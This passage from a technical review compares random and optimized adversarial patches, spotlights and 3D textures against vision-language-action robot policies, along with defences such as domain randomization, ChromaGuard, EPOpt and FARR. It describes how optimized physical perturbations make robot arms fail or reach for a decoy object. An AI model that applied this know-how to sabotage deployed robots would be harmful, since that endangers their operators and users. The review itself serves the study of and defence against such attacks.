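Some of this benefit may not come from optimization. Each restart begins with noise, and the program changes a colour value by at most 2/255 of its range per step, so moving a value by half the range takes at least 64 steps. The encoder therefore trains on nearly random patches for a while after every restart.

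The gains against optimized patches varied by task suite. Under the encoder attack, the fine-tuned policy kept 74% of its normal successes on Spatial, 50% on Object, 34% on Goal and 17% on Long. Long tasks give a patch more opportunities to push the arm off course, which may explain the low figure. The policy also fails about half of those tasks without any patch, so even a small disturbance may be enough to make it fail.

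An attacker would choose the most effective attack, which after fine-tuning was the action attack on every suite, with failure rates of 91.6% on Goal and 97.4% on Long. The encoder was trained only against patches that disturbed its own vectors. Small changes that remain in those vectors may still strongly affect the backbone, and the action attack can search for them.

Xu and colleagues don't say whether they optimized the patches again on the fine-tuned encoder. If they reused the patches made for the original policy, the figures after fine-tuning are too optimistic.

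Another of their results indicates how large this effect could be. Developers usually adapt a general version of OpenVLA to LIBERO by further training. Patches optimized on the general version caused 75% failures on the adapted policies, compared with 100% for patches optimized on the adapted policies. Ordinary further training, with no defence, had therefore weakened the old patches by 25 points. Xu and colleagues attribute a 34-point drop under the encoder attack to their defence. The two kinds of training differ too much to simply subtract one figure from the other, but reused patches could account for a large part of that drop.

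The comparison also lacks a policy fine-tuned on random patches. Running the same program without optimizing the patches would have produced one and shown how much the optimization contributes. The experiment shows only that fine-tuning on a mix of optimized and nearly random patches protects against random patches and partly protects against optimized ones, though it is unclear whether those optimized patches were new.

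### Random patches as a control for robot policies

Several studies test undefended policies with both random and optimized patches. Xu and colleagues tested two policies that also use a wrist camera, with a separate patch for each camera. OpenVLA-OFT failed 2.8% of its tasks without a patch, 14.3% with random patches and 64.8% with optimized ones. $\pi_0$ failed 14.7%, 19.4% and 46.1%, respectively. The additional camera may help, as Xu and colleagues suggest, but both policies differ from OpenVLA in many other ways.

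In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) put their patch into the simulated scene instead of pasting it at a fixed place in the digital image. The patch is a flat 25 cm square that lies under an object the robot has to handle. Its apparent size and angle change with each camera's view, and objects in front of it hide parts of it.

Liu and colleagues optimized two versions of the patch on FastWAM, a world action model (a policy that also learns to predict how the scene will develop). They then tested both on four other policies without further optimization. The random patch had the same size and position as the optimized ones. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, from 400 attempts per policy and condition.

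| Policy | No patch | Random patch | Optimized patch, version 1 | Optimized patch, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 95.50 | 62.25 | 35.25 | 32.50 |
| LaWAM | 99.00 | 92.25 | 41.75 | 36.75 |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.50 | 86.00 | 41.25 | 38.75 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25 | 87.50 | 49.25 | 50.00 |
| $\pi_0$ | 93.00 | 76.25 | 24.25 | 26.00 |

The optimized patches did much more harm than the random one on every policy, including those the attacker couldn't access. But the random patch still caused about half of the total loss on FastWAM and about a quarter on $\pi_0$.

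In one case, optimizing the patch made no clear difference. On the Spatial suite, FastWAM completed 55% of its tasks with the random patch and 58% and 49% with the two optimized versions. Each figure comes from 100 attempts, so chance alone could produce differences of this size.

For this policy, the patch's position mattered at least as much as its content. When Liu and colleagues moved the first optimized version to the lower right of the table as seen by the main camera, FastWAM completed 85.25% of its tasks, compared with 62.25% with a random patch under the object. They had optimized the patch for use under an object, so one optimized for the table's edge might do more harm there. Even so, a fair control patch must match the optimized patch in position as well as size.

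None of the five policies in this study were trained on patches. The random-patch column therefore measures how an unfamiliar square affects an undefended policy. It does not measure how well a policy trained on random patches would cope with optimized ones.

In 2023, Strack and colleagues found that training an infrared detector on random patches, without the extra class, raised its score under a noise patch from 64.4 to 84.1. Its score under the textured patch was still only 50.9, so testing with noise alone would have missed the defended detector's main weakness.

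### The missing robot experiment

No robot study appears to have compared random and optimized patches directly, by training a copy of the same policy on each and then attacking both copies adaptively. The effort required may be one reason. In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) call adversarial training of large VLAs "practically prohibitive" because it needs enormous amounts of interactive data and computing, and may make the policy worse at its tasks. They therefore imitated a robust model instead of training one, adding small changes to the images to counteract their patch as they optimized it.

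Their objection applies to training a whole policy. Xu and colleagues avoided much of the expense by fine-tuning only the encoder, and their program could be the basis for the missing comparison. Three copies of OpenVLA would receive the same number of updates on the same images, one with no patches, one with random patches and one with optimized patches. The copy without patches is necessary because further training alone can make old patches less effective.

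The random patches would need varied textures, sizes and positions, since black squares did poorly in the infrared study. The adversarial copy would need a search that keeps up with the changing encoder. After training, the experimenters would optimize new patches against each copy, using both the encoder attack and the action attack, and would raise the number of steps and restarts until the failure rates stopped rising. A random patch at the same positions would serve as the control.

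The 2020 classifier results suggest that the randomly trained copy would do fairly well under a short attack and badly under a long one. The numbers may not carry over, because the attacker needs a universal patch that works from changing viewpoints, which is harder to make than a patch for a single photograph. But a 50 by 50 patch gives the attacker far more colour values to set than the 192 in the classifier test, and the policy acts on many images in a row, so one serious mistake can ruin the task.

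The result could also depend on what makes a patch harmful to a robot. Xu and colleagues noticed that their optimized patches looked somewhat like robot arms. They suspect that the encoder has overfitted to the arm, which appears in every training image from the main camera. If so, random pictures of robot arms might do much more harm than random noise, and training on such pictures might protect a policy better than training on noise. Their control used only noise, so this alternative, which needs less computation than optimization, remains untested.

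## Optimized lighting and objects: where random variation does better

A lamp has only a few settings, so random sampling can cover them far better than it can cover the thousands of colour values in a patch. Training with random variation should therefore protect a robot better against adversarial lighting than against adversarial patches. The spotlight experiments of Watanabe and colleagues support this, but the same training left their robot unable to tell a red ball from a blue one.

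### A spotlight with six settings

The simulated tests use SmolVLA, a VLA built on a vision-language network with 500 million parameters. Watanabe and colleagues ran a black-box search of 300 trials to find lamp settings that made tasks fail and drove the gripper far from its normal path. For comparison, they also drew new random lamp settings for each of 500 attempts per suite.

They then trained another copy of SmolVLA on images with randomly altered colours. The training program could shift the hue to any point on the colour circle, multiply saturation by up to 4 and brightness by 0.2 to 3, and vary contrast and sharpness over narrower ranges. These changes applied to whole recorded images, so this copy was never trained on an actual spotlight or its shadows. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

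| Suite | Training | Normal light | Random spotlights | Optimized spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Ordinary | 83.0 | 15.4 | 0.0 |
| Spatial | Random colours | 79.4 | 77.4 | 78.8 |
| Object | Ordinary | 89.4 | 7.8 | 0.0 |
| Object | Random colours | 89.8 | 91.6 | 93.2 |
| Long | Ordinary | 58.4 | 22.4 | 0.0 |
| Long | Random colours | 50.2 | 49.2 | 47.2 |

Random colours protected the model almost completely against both kinds of lamp, but lowered clean performance by about eight points on Long and by less elsewhere. The remaining failures could still be large. In attempts on Long that failed only under the optimized lamp, the gripper strayed up to 64 cm from its normal path, compared with 115.5 cm for the undefended model.

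Most of the harm to the undefended model didn't require optimization. Random lamps caused 81% as much loss as the optimized lamp on Spatial, 91% on Object and 62% on Long. With patches on OpenVLA, random noise caused less than a third as much loss as optimized patches did. Watanabe and colleagues conclude that poor generalization to ordinary changes is a more basic problem for current VLAs than weakness against sophisticated attacks. An optimized lamp also cut OpenVLA's success from 84.0% to 1.6% on Spatial, from 64.8% to 11.2% on Object and from 54.8% to 10.4% on Long.

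Random lighting isn't always this harmful, even when it has few settings. *Shedding Light on VLN Robustness* (2025) tests how agents that follow written directions through a building respond when an attacker changes the intensity of the indoor lights. Attack success rates ranged from 12.2% to 75.0% with random intensities and from 47.3% to 100% with optimized ones. Switching lights during the journey, which the spotlight experiments don't cover, could also steer agents off course where constant lighting had little effect.

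### Was the lamp optimized again for the defended model?

On Spatial and Object, the model trained on random colours did slightly better under the optimized lamp than under random ones. A search aimed at this model should have found a lamp at least as harmful as the average random one, but Watanabe and colleagues don't say whether they repeated the search for it. They may have reused the lamp optimized for the undefended model. The differences are small enough to be chance, so it is also possible that they did repeat the search and that no lamp within the allowed ranges does this model much harm.

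The random lamps give some information about which is more likely. Suppose a fraction $f$ of all lamp settings stops the defended model completely and the others have no effect. Random lamps would then reduce its success on Spatial from 79.4% to $79.4(1-f)$%. The measured 77.4% gives $f \approx 2.5\%$, and sampling error allows for at most about 9%. Large harmful regions are therefore unlikely. But if only one setting in a thousand were harmful, 500 random lamps would include no harmful setting about 61% of the time, and a guided search might still find one.

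The defended model's 78.8% is therefore an upper limit on its success rate under an adaptive attack. The true rate is probably only slightly lower, because the lamp has few settings.

The results on a real robot have the same gap. Watanabe and colleagues took several candidate lamps from the simulator, limited their colours to red, green and blue, and kept the one that worked best on the physical robot. They don't say which model they used to choose it. They also say they have not explored attacks that adapt while the robot is moving.

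### What the model lost

To find out how the defended model withstood the lamp, Watanabe and colleagues converted the camera images to grey during the test. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed in colour and in grey. The 81.2 for Spatial differs slightly from the 83.0 in the lamp test, although the model is the same.

| Suite | Ordinary training | Training on random colours |
|---|---|---|
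| Spatial | 81.2 → 0.0 | 79.4 → 80.1 |
| Object | 89.4 → 10.0 | 89.8 → 90.5 |
| Long | 58.4 → 0.0 | 50.2 → 47.8 |

The model trained on random colours did just as well without colour. LIBERO tasks rarely involve two objects that differ only in colour, so its normal LIBERO scores did not reveal a problem.

This test can't measure how much the undefended model relied on colour, since that model might have failed only because grey images were new to it. The other model was trained on some nearly grey images, which a saturation factor close to 0 produces. Success on grey images also doesn't prove that a model ignores colour when it is available. Testing that requires a task in which the right action depends on colour.

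Watanabe and colleagues built such a task for a small real robot arm. In one version, the arm puts a red ball in a bin. In the other, there is a red ball and a blue ball of the same shape, and the instruction names one of them. They tested SmolVLA and $\pi_{0.5}$, a successor to $\pi_0$, each with ordinary training, training with random colours, and their method, ChromaGuard, which leaves hue unchanged. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts.

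| Model | Training | One ball, normal light | One ball, spotlight | Two balls, normal light | Two balls, spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | Ordinary | 67.5 | 0.0 | 78.8 | 21.3 |
| SmolVLA | Random colours | 77.5 | 67.5 | 48.8 | 37.5 |
| SmolVLA | ChromaGuard | 85.0 | 67.5 | 95.0 | 88.8 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | Ordinary | 77.5 | 25.0 | 47.5 | 18.8 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | Random colours | 77.5 | 77.5 | 40.0 | 47.5 |
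| $\pi_{0.5}$ | ChromaGuard | 80.0 | 77.5 | 51.3 | 55.0 |

Random colours were an excellent defence when there was only one ball, but with two balls they cut SmolVLA's success rate in normal light from 78.8% to 48.8%. The robot succeeded with the right ball in 39 of 80 attempts and grasped the wrong one in 37, about what it would have achieved by choosing a ball at random. Grasping the wrong ball accounted for about 90% of the failures.

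Even after ordinary training, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded with the right ball 38 times and took the wrong one 35 times, so it had no working ability to distinguish colours to begin with. Watanabe and colleagues suspect its earlier training is the cause. Its scores after ChromaGuard are also at chance level, so the evidence that ChromaGuard preserves colour comes from SmolVLA alone.

The paper's text mentions 20 attempts with one ball and 40 with two, but the percentages and error margins in its results fit 40 and 80 attempts. Its abstract gives ChromaGuard 97.5% and 92.5% on the two-ball task, instead of the 95.0% and 88.8% reported elsewhere in the paper. Neither discrepancy affects the main result, because the drop from 78.8% to 48.8% is three times the margins of error, which are about 10 points.

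### Keeping hue fixed

ChromaGuard varies saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness over the same ranges as before and leaves hue unchanged. Watanabe and colleagues call it adversarial training and state its objective as a worst case, but they describe no search for the worst settings and report that it takes about as much computation as ordinary augmentation. The training program therefore probably draws the settings at random, which would make ChromaGuard domain randomization applied to recorded images. If so, SmolVLA's 88.8% under the spotlight is a success for random variation. The paper does not compare ChromaGuard with a version that clearly searches for the worst colours.

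Watanabe and colleagues tested which changes mattered, using SmolVLA and the two balls, with 40 attempts for each variant. With hue already fixed, also fixing brightness reduced success under the spotlight to 60.0%, fixing sharpness reduced it to 62.5%, and fixing contrast reduced it to 75.0%. Fixing saturation gave 87.5%, almost the same as the full method, so varying it may be unnecessary. Using narrow ranges for saturation and brightness gave only 45.0%. The robot never took the wrong ball in normal light with any of these variants, which is good evidence that random hue destroyed the model's use of colour.

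A harder task used red and pink objects, which have similar hues and differ mainly in saturation and brightness. ChromaGuard reached 82.5% in normal light, compared with 65.0% after ordinary training and 50.0% after training on random colours, even though it varies both saturation and brightness and so could have erased the difference. One possible reason is that it changes the whole image by the same factor, so red usually remains more saturated than the pink beside it. Under the spotlight, ChromaGuard reached 72.5%, and every failure involved the wrong object.

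That last result suggests that an adaptive attacker might target hue. A coloured lamp changes a ball's apparent hue, and ChromaGuard's training images contain no changes in hue. An attacker optimizing a lamp against ChromaGuard on the two-ball task could try to make the balls look alike, which would work poorly against a model that ignores colour.

### Which features a range teaches a model to ignore

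When a training program changes a property at random and keeps the action label the same, the network learns that the property is irrelevant to the action. That lesson is useful for wallpaper but false for the colour of a ball named in the instruction, because the correct action depends on that colour.

Measurements inside a network show how specific this effect is. In *When Does Cross-View Consistency Matter in Multi-View Appearance Augmentation?*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained policies on seven LIBERO tasks. They measured the distance between the networks' internal features for two appearances of the same physical situation, and compared it with the distance for two situations with the same appearance. A low ratio of the first distance to the second means that appearance has little influence.

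Random textures and lighting reduced this ratio for general appearance from 0.216 to about 0.04. The ratio for the target object's colour stayed at about 0.16, and fell to 0.048 only when the training program recoloured the target. These measurements come from one training run per task and four situations in each, so the exact values are uncertain, but the pattern is clear. Success on LIBERO hardly changed when the target's colour varied too, so the scores again did not reveal this difference.

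The policies trained on random textures and lighting ignored appearance but still relied on geometry. Their success rate fell by 33 percentage points when Jiang and colleagues shifted the target by 10 cm in only the wrist camera's image.

Leaving a property out of the random changes has the opposite risk. The robot policy in *Learning to Manipulate Anywhere* (2024) coped with new tables, backgrounds and colourful distractors, but failed when the target object changed colour. Whether this is a fault depends on the job. A robot that clears any cup off a table should ignore the cup's colour. *RoboBERT* (2025) uses random colour changes to make a robot model rely less on colour, on the grounds that edges and shapes carry more of the relevant information.

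Keeping hue fixed isn't always best, because real cameras differ. *SimWeaver* (2026), which trains policies in simulation to handle deformable objects with a real robot, measured three cameras with identical settings and found colour casts that differed by about 39 units on a scale from 0 to 255. It based its randomization ranges on these measurements, including hue shifts of up to 0.15 of the colour circle, or 54 degrees. Without random changes to colour and brightness, success on the real robot fell to 0% on all five tasks. This test removed all the changes together, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from hue.

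Hue shifts of up to 54 degrees can be safe where shifts of up to 180 are not, because pure red and pure blue are 120 degrees apart on the colour circle. If each shifts by less than 60 degrees, no shifted red has the same hue as a shifted blue, and the network can still learn the difference. With shifts of up to 180 degrees, either ball can have any hue. Red and orange are about 30 degrees apart, so shifts of up to 54 degrees could give them the same hue. An engineer therefore needs to know how much the cameras and lamps vary and which colours the robot has to tell apart.

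### Textures on three-dimensional objects

An attacker who can choose an object's surface pattern has far more freedom than one who controls only a lamp. The pattern also stays attached to the object when the camera moves, while a flat patch shrinks and distorts when seen at an oblique angle. In *Tex3D*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) optimized such textures for the objects a robot had to handle in LIBERO. The table shows the average percentage of failed tasks over the four suites, for textures optimized only to make the task fail.

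| Policy | Normal texture | Random-noise texture | Optimized texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 24.1 | 31.1 | 88.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 6.5 | 76.0 |
| $\pi_0$ | 4.6 | 10.7 | 71.8 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 2.8 | 7.4 | 69.3 |

Random noise caused between 3% and 11% of the harm that the optimized texture did. Painting the object plain green, red, yellow or blue also did little harm, raising failures by at most 8.8 points on the two OpenVLA models. Random lamp settings, by contrast, had caused most of the harm that optimized settings did. The two results are only roughly comparable, because the experiments used different policies and a random lamp may change the image more than noise on one object does. Still, the difference is in the expected direction, since a texture has more free values to optimize than a lamp.

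On a real arm with a single camera, Chen and colleagues measured failure rates of about 67% with printed textured objects, compared with 41% to 57% for flat patches. In simulation, common image filters such as compression, blur and added noise left the failure rate under attack at about 87%. Textures were less effective when reused on another policy, but those optimized on OpenVLA still made $\pi_0$ fail between 35% and 44% of its tasks, depending on the suite.

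Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Patch*, gave the object the more specific purpose of luring the gripper away from its target. Their policy is a small network that has to reach a soup can using only images from a wrist camera. In simulation, the textured object drew the gripper to itself in an average of 57.9% of attempts across viewing angles, compared with 39.9% for a flat patch made under the same conditions. At the most oblique angles, the figures were 34.2% and 10.6%.

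They then printed textures for a cube and a cylinder and placed them in front of a real Fetch robot. The attacker had access to the whole policy. The textures had been optimized in simulation under randomly varied lighting, so here domain randomization helped the attack. Each row of the table covers 30 attempts, and the robot reaches an object if it comes within 10 cm of it.

| Target | Textured object | Missed the target (%) | Reached the textured object instead (%) |
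|---|---|---|---|
| Soup can | Cube | 73.3 | 60.0 |
| Soup can | Cylinder | 76.7 | 73.3 |
| Cube-shaped object | Cube | 60.0 | 50.0 |
| Cube-shaped object | Cylinder | 63.3 | 53.3 |

In simulation, the same objects made the robot miss 81% to 85% of the time, which means much of the effect carried over to printed objects under real light. With dimmer or brighter lamps, the robot still missed 60% to 73% of the time. The miss rate fell to 50% when a monitor projected changing light onto the scene, and to between 50% and 57% when other objects hid 40% to 70% of the textured object.

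The samples are small, so a miss rate of 73.3% in 30 attempts is compatible with a true rate of about 56% to 86%. The robot only had to reach for an object, not grasp or move it. Lee and colleagues report no trials with a random texture, although one of their simulated experiments partly fills that gap. In that experiment, a texture optimized to disturb the policy, but not to attract the gripper, caused misses in 15.2% of attempts, compared with 81.8% for the full attack. The object's odd appearance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the result.

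Neither study attacked a policy trained with random or adversarial textures. Chen and colleagues suggest that more varied training scenes might help. The lamp results make that reasonable for plain colours and ordinary material changes, but randomly generated textures will almost never include one of the optimized patterns.

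## Choosing hard scenes: adversarial domain randomization

Most randomly sampled scenes are ones the model already handles. Even in the easy version of the lamp example, harmful scenes made up only 1.6% of the training data. Adversarial domain randomization uses the same simulator and scene parameters but samples hard scenes more often. The designer chooses how strongly to favour them, anywhere from optimizing the plain average to optimizing the worst case.

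### From the average to the worst case

Suppose a robot has to pick up the red ball in ten equally likely scenes. Eight have ordinary light, one has strong glare and one is almost dark. The table gives made-up losses for three policies. The cautious policy barely moves the arm, so its loss is the same in every scene.

| Policy | Each ordinary scene | Glare | Almost dark | Average of all ten | Average of the worst two | Worst scene |
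|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.1 | 3 | 5 | 0.88 | 4.0 | 5 |
| Balanced | 0.8 | 1 | 4 | 1.14 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Cautious | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3 |

The fast policy has the lowest average over all ten scenes, so uniform sampling selects it. An adversary with full control would always show the dark scene, where the policy that barely moves does best. Averaging over the worst two scenes selects the balanced policy.

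That last measure is the conditional value at risk, the average loss over the worst fraction $\epsilon$ of scenes. If $\ell_\epsilon$ is the loss that a fraction $\epsilon$ of the scenes reach or exceed, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\epsilon(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\big[\, L(\theta, x_\xi, y_\xi) \;\big|\; L(\theta, x_\xi, y_\xi) \ge \ell_\epsilon \,\big].$$

With $\epsilon = 1$ this is the ordinary average, and as $\epsilon$ shrinks it approaches the maximum. It also equals the highest average loss an adversary can cause by changing how often each scene appears, if no scene can become more than $1/\epsilon$ times as likely as before. In the example $\epsilon$ is 0.2, so the adversary can raise a scene's share from 10% to at most 50%. It does the most harm by showing the glare half the time and the dark scene the other half.

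Rare scenes still get limited protection. If only one draw in a thousand resembles the room where the robot will work, the loss there can be up to 100 times the average loss over the worst 10% of draws, and up to 1,000 times the average over all draws.

*EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) applies this objective to simulated robots with varying physical properties, such as torso mass and ground friction. In each round, it runs the policy once on each of 240 sampled versions of the robot, then updates the policy using only the 10% of runs with the lowest reward.

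In the 2016 experiments, a one-legged hopping robot trained this way stayed upright at every torso mass tested, while robots trained on a single mass fell over when the mass changed slightly. Rajeswaran and colleagues saw almost no loss of performance at any one mass, so in this case robustness did not require the extreme caution of the third policy in the table.

The selection has two weaknesses. Each version of the robot gets only one run, so a low reward may come from an unlucky start rather than difficult physics. And if one version in a thousand is harmful, 240 draws will miss them all about 79% of the time. A sampler that learns where the hard scenes are could draw them more often.

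### A sampler that learns which scenes are hard

Khirodkar and colleagues built such a sampler for images in 2018. Its training loop has four steps:

1. The sampler draws scene parameters for a batch of scenes.
2. The simulator renders the scenes with their labels, and the learner (the vision network) trains on them.
3. The sampler draws a second batch, the simulator renders it, and the program measures the learner's loss on each scene without training on it.
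4. The program adjusts the sampler so that scenes with a high loss become more likely.

Step 4 uses REINFORCE, a standard method from reinforcement learning. Write $q_\omega(\xi)$ for the probability that a sampler with parameters $\omega$ draws scene $\xi$, $r(\xi)$ for the reward it receives, and $b$ for a baseline computed from earlier rewards. With $M$ scenes and step size $\alpha$, the update is

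$$\omega \leftarrow \omega + \frac{\alpha}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \nabla_\omega \log q_\omega(\xi_i)\,\big[\,r(\xi_i) - b\,\big].$$

Suppose the sampler chooses a dim or a bright lamp with equal probability, and the learner's loss is 0.9 under the dim lamp and 0.1 under the bright one. If the reward is the loss and the baseline is 0.5, the reward minus the baseline is +0.4 for the dim lamp and −0.4 for the bright one, so the update makes dim scenes more frequent. The update needs only one number per rendered scene, so it works with simulators that provide no gradients, unlike the pixel search in adversarial training, which depends on gradients.

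The 2018 text, however, defines the reward as minus the loss and then maximizes it, contradicting the objective just above it, in which the adversary maximizes the loss. Taken literally, the reward would favour the bright lamp and fill the training data with easy scenes. The printed formula probably has a sign error that was not in the experiments, because the trained samplers did produce hard scenes. For object detection, Khirodkar and colleagues also describe a reward with the right sign, minus the overlap between the predicted and the true box.

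They tested the method on three kinds of images. The simplest task was to name an object's colour in CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes of plain shapes. The sampler chose among 252 combinations of shape, material, colour and size. In preliminary tests in 2018, training only on small objects gave perfect accuracy, but training only on large ones did not. The sampler soon concentrated on small objects, and accuracy then rose faster than with uniform sampling. Both methods used the same number of rendered images, but the uniformly trained network learned from both batches in each round, while the network trained with the sampler learned from only one.

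Syn2Real tests whether a network trained on rendered objects recognizes real photographs in 12 classes. In this test, the sampler chose only which class to render next. In 2018, average accuracy rose from 25.5% with uniform sampling to 27.1% with this sampler. Seven classes improved and five got worse. Accuracy rose from 3% to 10% on trucks and from 3% to 12% on bicycles, but fell from 48% to 40% on aeroplanes and from 55% to 48% on trains. The lowest accuracy on any class rose from 3% to 9%, as one would expect from a method that gives up some average performance for a better worst case.

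Adding unlabelled real photographs to training helped far more than choosing hard classes. In the same 2018 experiment, it raised average accuracy to 47.6% with uniform sampling and 50.5% with the learned sampler.

In the third test, the network detected cars in two outdoor scenes from VIRAT, a collection of surveillance videos. The sampler set the positions of cars, people and distractors on the ground, and the simulator drew their textures, sizes and poses at random. The table gives average precision in 2018.

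| Training | Scene 1 | Scene 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labelled photographs (MS-COCO) | 92.9 | 85.5 |
| 5,000 rendered images, uniform sampling | 96.5 | 88.1 |
| 5,000 rendered images, learned sampler | 97.6 | 94.7 |
| 10,000 rendered images, uniform sampling | 98.9 | 97.6 |
| 10,000 rendered images, learned sampler | 98.2 | 96.4 |

With 5,000 images, the learned sampler helped most in the second scene, where the image edge often cuts off part of a car. With 10,000 images, uniform sampling did slightly better in both scenes. Khirodkar and colleagues explain that each image contains about ten objects, so 10,000 uniform images already include enough difficult ones. The learned sampler reached good accuracy with fewer images but did not raise the best accuracy achievable with the simulator.

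These tests also measure average performance on ordinary pictures. Nobody searched for the surveillance images or lamp settings on which the trained networks did worst, so the 2018 results are better evidence about efficient use of training images than about robustness to an attacker.

### Rewarding unusual behaviour

Signs other than high loss can also show that a scene is worth training on. *Active Domain Randomization* (Mehta, Diaz et al., 2019) rewarded its sampler for settings in which the policy behaved differently from usual.

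Their program runs the same policy in a reference environment with default settings and in an altered one. A discriminator network uses the states and actions to estimate the probability that a run came from an altered environment. The sampler, which chooses the altered settings, receives more reward when this probability is higher. As the policy improves in a difficult setting, its behaviour there should come to resemble its behaviour in the reference environment. The reward then falls, and the sampler moves to other settings. Ten or more samplers work at once, and a term in their training keeps them from all choosing the same settings.

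A 2019 test used a simulated lunar lander with engine strengths between 8 and 20, where weaker engines make landing harder. The samplers first covered the range almost evenly, then concentrated on strong engines, and finally on weak ones once the policy had learned to land with the rest. With weak engines, the resulting policy landed nearly as well as one trained on a range the researchers had picked by hand, while a policy trained with uniform sampling failed.

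In 2019, Mehta and colleagues also transferred policies to a small real robot arm, which had to touch a goal in one task and push a puck in another. They ran 125 trials for each method and setting. The new method's results were similar to or better than those of uniform sampling and varied less from run to run.

All of these settings were physical quantities, and a policy should sometimes behave differently when the physics changes. A robot should push harder if friction is higher, but the discriminator may detect the harder push and reward a setting that the policy already handles correctly. The signal would be more reliable for wallpaper or lamp colour, which don't affect the right action, so any difference in behaviour is suspect. It would be misleading again if the sampler moved the target object, because the right action would then change.

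### Impossible scenes and adversaries that are too strong

In the lunar lander experiment, Mehta and colleagues first allowed engine strengths from 6 to 20. Below about 8, the lander almost always hit the ground too fast, whatever the policy did. The samplers concentrated on those settings, and the policies trained on them were useless. Uniform sampling largely avoids this problem. The 2019 experiment worked after they raised the lower limit to 8.

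For a camera-guided robot, the obvious equivalent is a blacked-out image, but a coloured lamp that makes the red and blue balls look the same is another. The robot can still reach for a ball, but no policy can tell from that image which ball the instruction means.

Even when every scene is solvable, an adversary can be too strong. An untrained policy that sees only the hardest scenes may never succeed, and then it has no successful attempts to learn from. Rajeswaran and colleagues saw signs of this in 2016 when they trained on only the worst runs from the start. Learning became unstable, so they used all the runs in the first rounds and selected the worst ones later. Mehta and colleagues argue that the adversaries in earlier work, which push the robot, would, once trained, overpower any new policy and prevent it from learning.

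An over-strong adversary needs a gradual start or a limit on how often it intervenes, but an impossible scene has to be removed. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (Lanier, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) automated the removal with a method called FARR.

FARR counts a scene as feasible if some policy, trained on that scene alone, can reach an expected reward of at least $\lambda$. The adversary can still propose an impossible scene but pays a large penalty for doing so. If $V_\xi(\pi)$ is the expected reward of policy $\pi$ in scene $\xi$, the two sides play for

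$$U(\pi, \xi) = \begin{cases} C & \text{if } \max_{\pi'} V_\xi(\pi') < \lambda, \\ V_\xi(\pi) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The policy maximizes $U$ and the adversary minimizes it. Since $C$ is a large positive number, an impossible scene is the adversary's worst choice.

In the ten-scene example, suppose no policy can bring the loss in the dark scene below 3, and an engineer excludes a scene as impossible if its loss can't go below 2. Without the dark scene, the three policies' highest losses are 3, 1 and 3, so training against a full adversary now selects the balanced policy instead of the one that barely moves.

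Lanier and colleagues illustrate the same effect with a bowl in one of three cabinets. The left cabinet is easy to reach, the middle is harder and the right is locked. The robot can't see where the bowl is, and it loses reward if it searches and fails. An ordinary adversary can always put the bowl in the locked cabinet, so the robot's best policy is never to search. With the penalty, the adversary puts the bowl in the middle cabinet and the robot learns to search.

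A small simulated game gave a more extreme result in 2022. An agent on a platform surrounded by lava searches for a goal it can't see, losing 1 point per step for up to 20 steps. If it steps into the lava, it loses 15 points and the game ends. An ordinary adversary always put the goal in the lava, and the agent learned to jump in immediately, because that loses fewer points than 20 steps of searching. Uniform sampling led to the same behavior, since most of the possible goal positions were in the lava. FARR produced an agent that searched the platform and did best on the hardest feasible goals.

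FARR also had the highest worst-case reward over feasible settings on three simulated walking robots subjected to random forces, although uniform sampling did about as well in some cases. Ordinary adversarial training consistently failed to produce a working policy in this 2022 comparison.

The method has to train a separate policy for each proposed scene to check whether the scene is feasible. If that training goes badly, the method treats a solvable scene as impossible and the robot never practises it. The adversary's search is also crude. Each round, the program adds a few random scenes and then works out which mixture of them is hardest. Lanier and colleagues name this as a limitation. In a space as large as the possible colourings of a patch, this search would have the same difficulty as random patches.

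### Learned pushes against walking robots

Experiments on four-legged robots provide the comparison that is missing for robot arms with cameras. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a controller under random disturbances, attacked it with learned ones, trained it further and then attacked it again with a new adversary. The disturbances were forces, movement commands and errors in the robot's estimate of its own tilt, and none altered a camera image.

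In 2024, Shi and colleagues trained an adversary, a network that observes the robot's state and chooses the next disturbance. In simulations with a simple controller, four standard tests with random pushes of up to 100 newtons caused no falls in 1,000 trials. The adversary's pushes, under the same limit, made the robot fall every time. Shi and colleagues also gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the robot with a joystick, and three succeeded.

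They then trained a similar controller with random pushes of up to 100 newtons that changed five times per second. It withstood stronger pushes than a controller trained without random pushes, but learned pushes of up to 100 newtons still made the robot fall. This 2024 result resembles the one for random patches. A harmful sequence of pushes requires many well-timed choices, and independent draws seldom produce one. Further training against learned pushes raised the force that a new adversary needed to make the robot fall.

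A separate experiment used a much stronger controller, developed for a competition in tunnels and caves. On a real robot, the controller lost its balance when the adversary combined misleading commands with tilt errors of up to 3 degrees, but not when the errors stayed within 2 degrees. Shi and colleagues (2024) trained this controller further in simulation, with a 5% chance that the learned adversary replaced the random disturbances. New adversaries trained against the improved controller could not topple it, even with tilt errors of up to 5 degrees.

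The improvement barely affected performance in ordinary use, where the difference between commanded and actual speed changed by less than 0.01 metres per second on each of four kinds of terrain. Shi and colleagues kept the adversary's share small because frequent attacks can make the robot overcautious, but they do not report how well other percentages would have worked.

These attacks were adaptive, which makes the evidence stronger than most of the results on robot arms. Still, an adversary can fail because it has the wrong reward. In one of the 2024 tests, an adversary trained only to minimize the controller's own reward made the robot walk badly but never made it fall, even with the simple controller. The adversary succeeded once its reward depended directly on falls and signs of instability. For a robot arm, a sampler rewarded for prediction error might likewise find scenes in which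 the arm moves inaccurately but still completes the task.

### Choosing corruptions for a VLA

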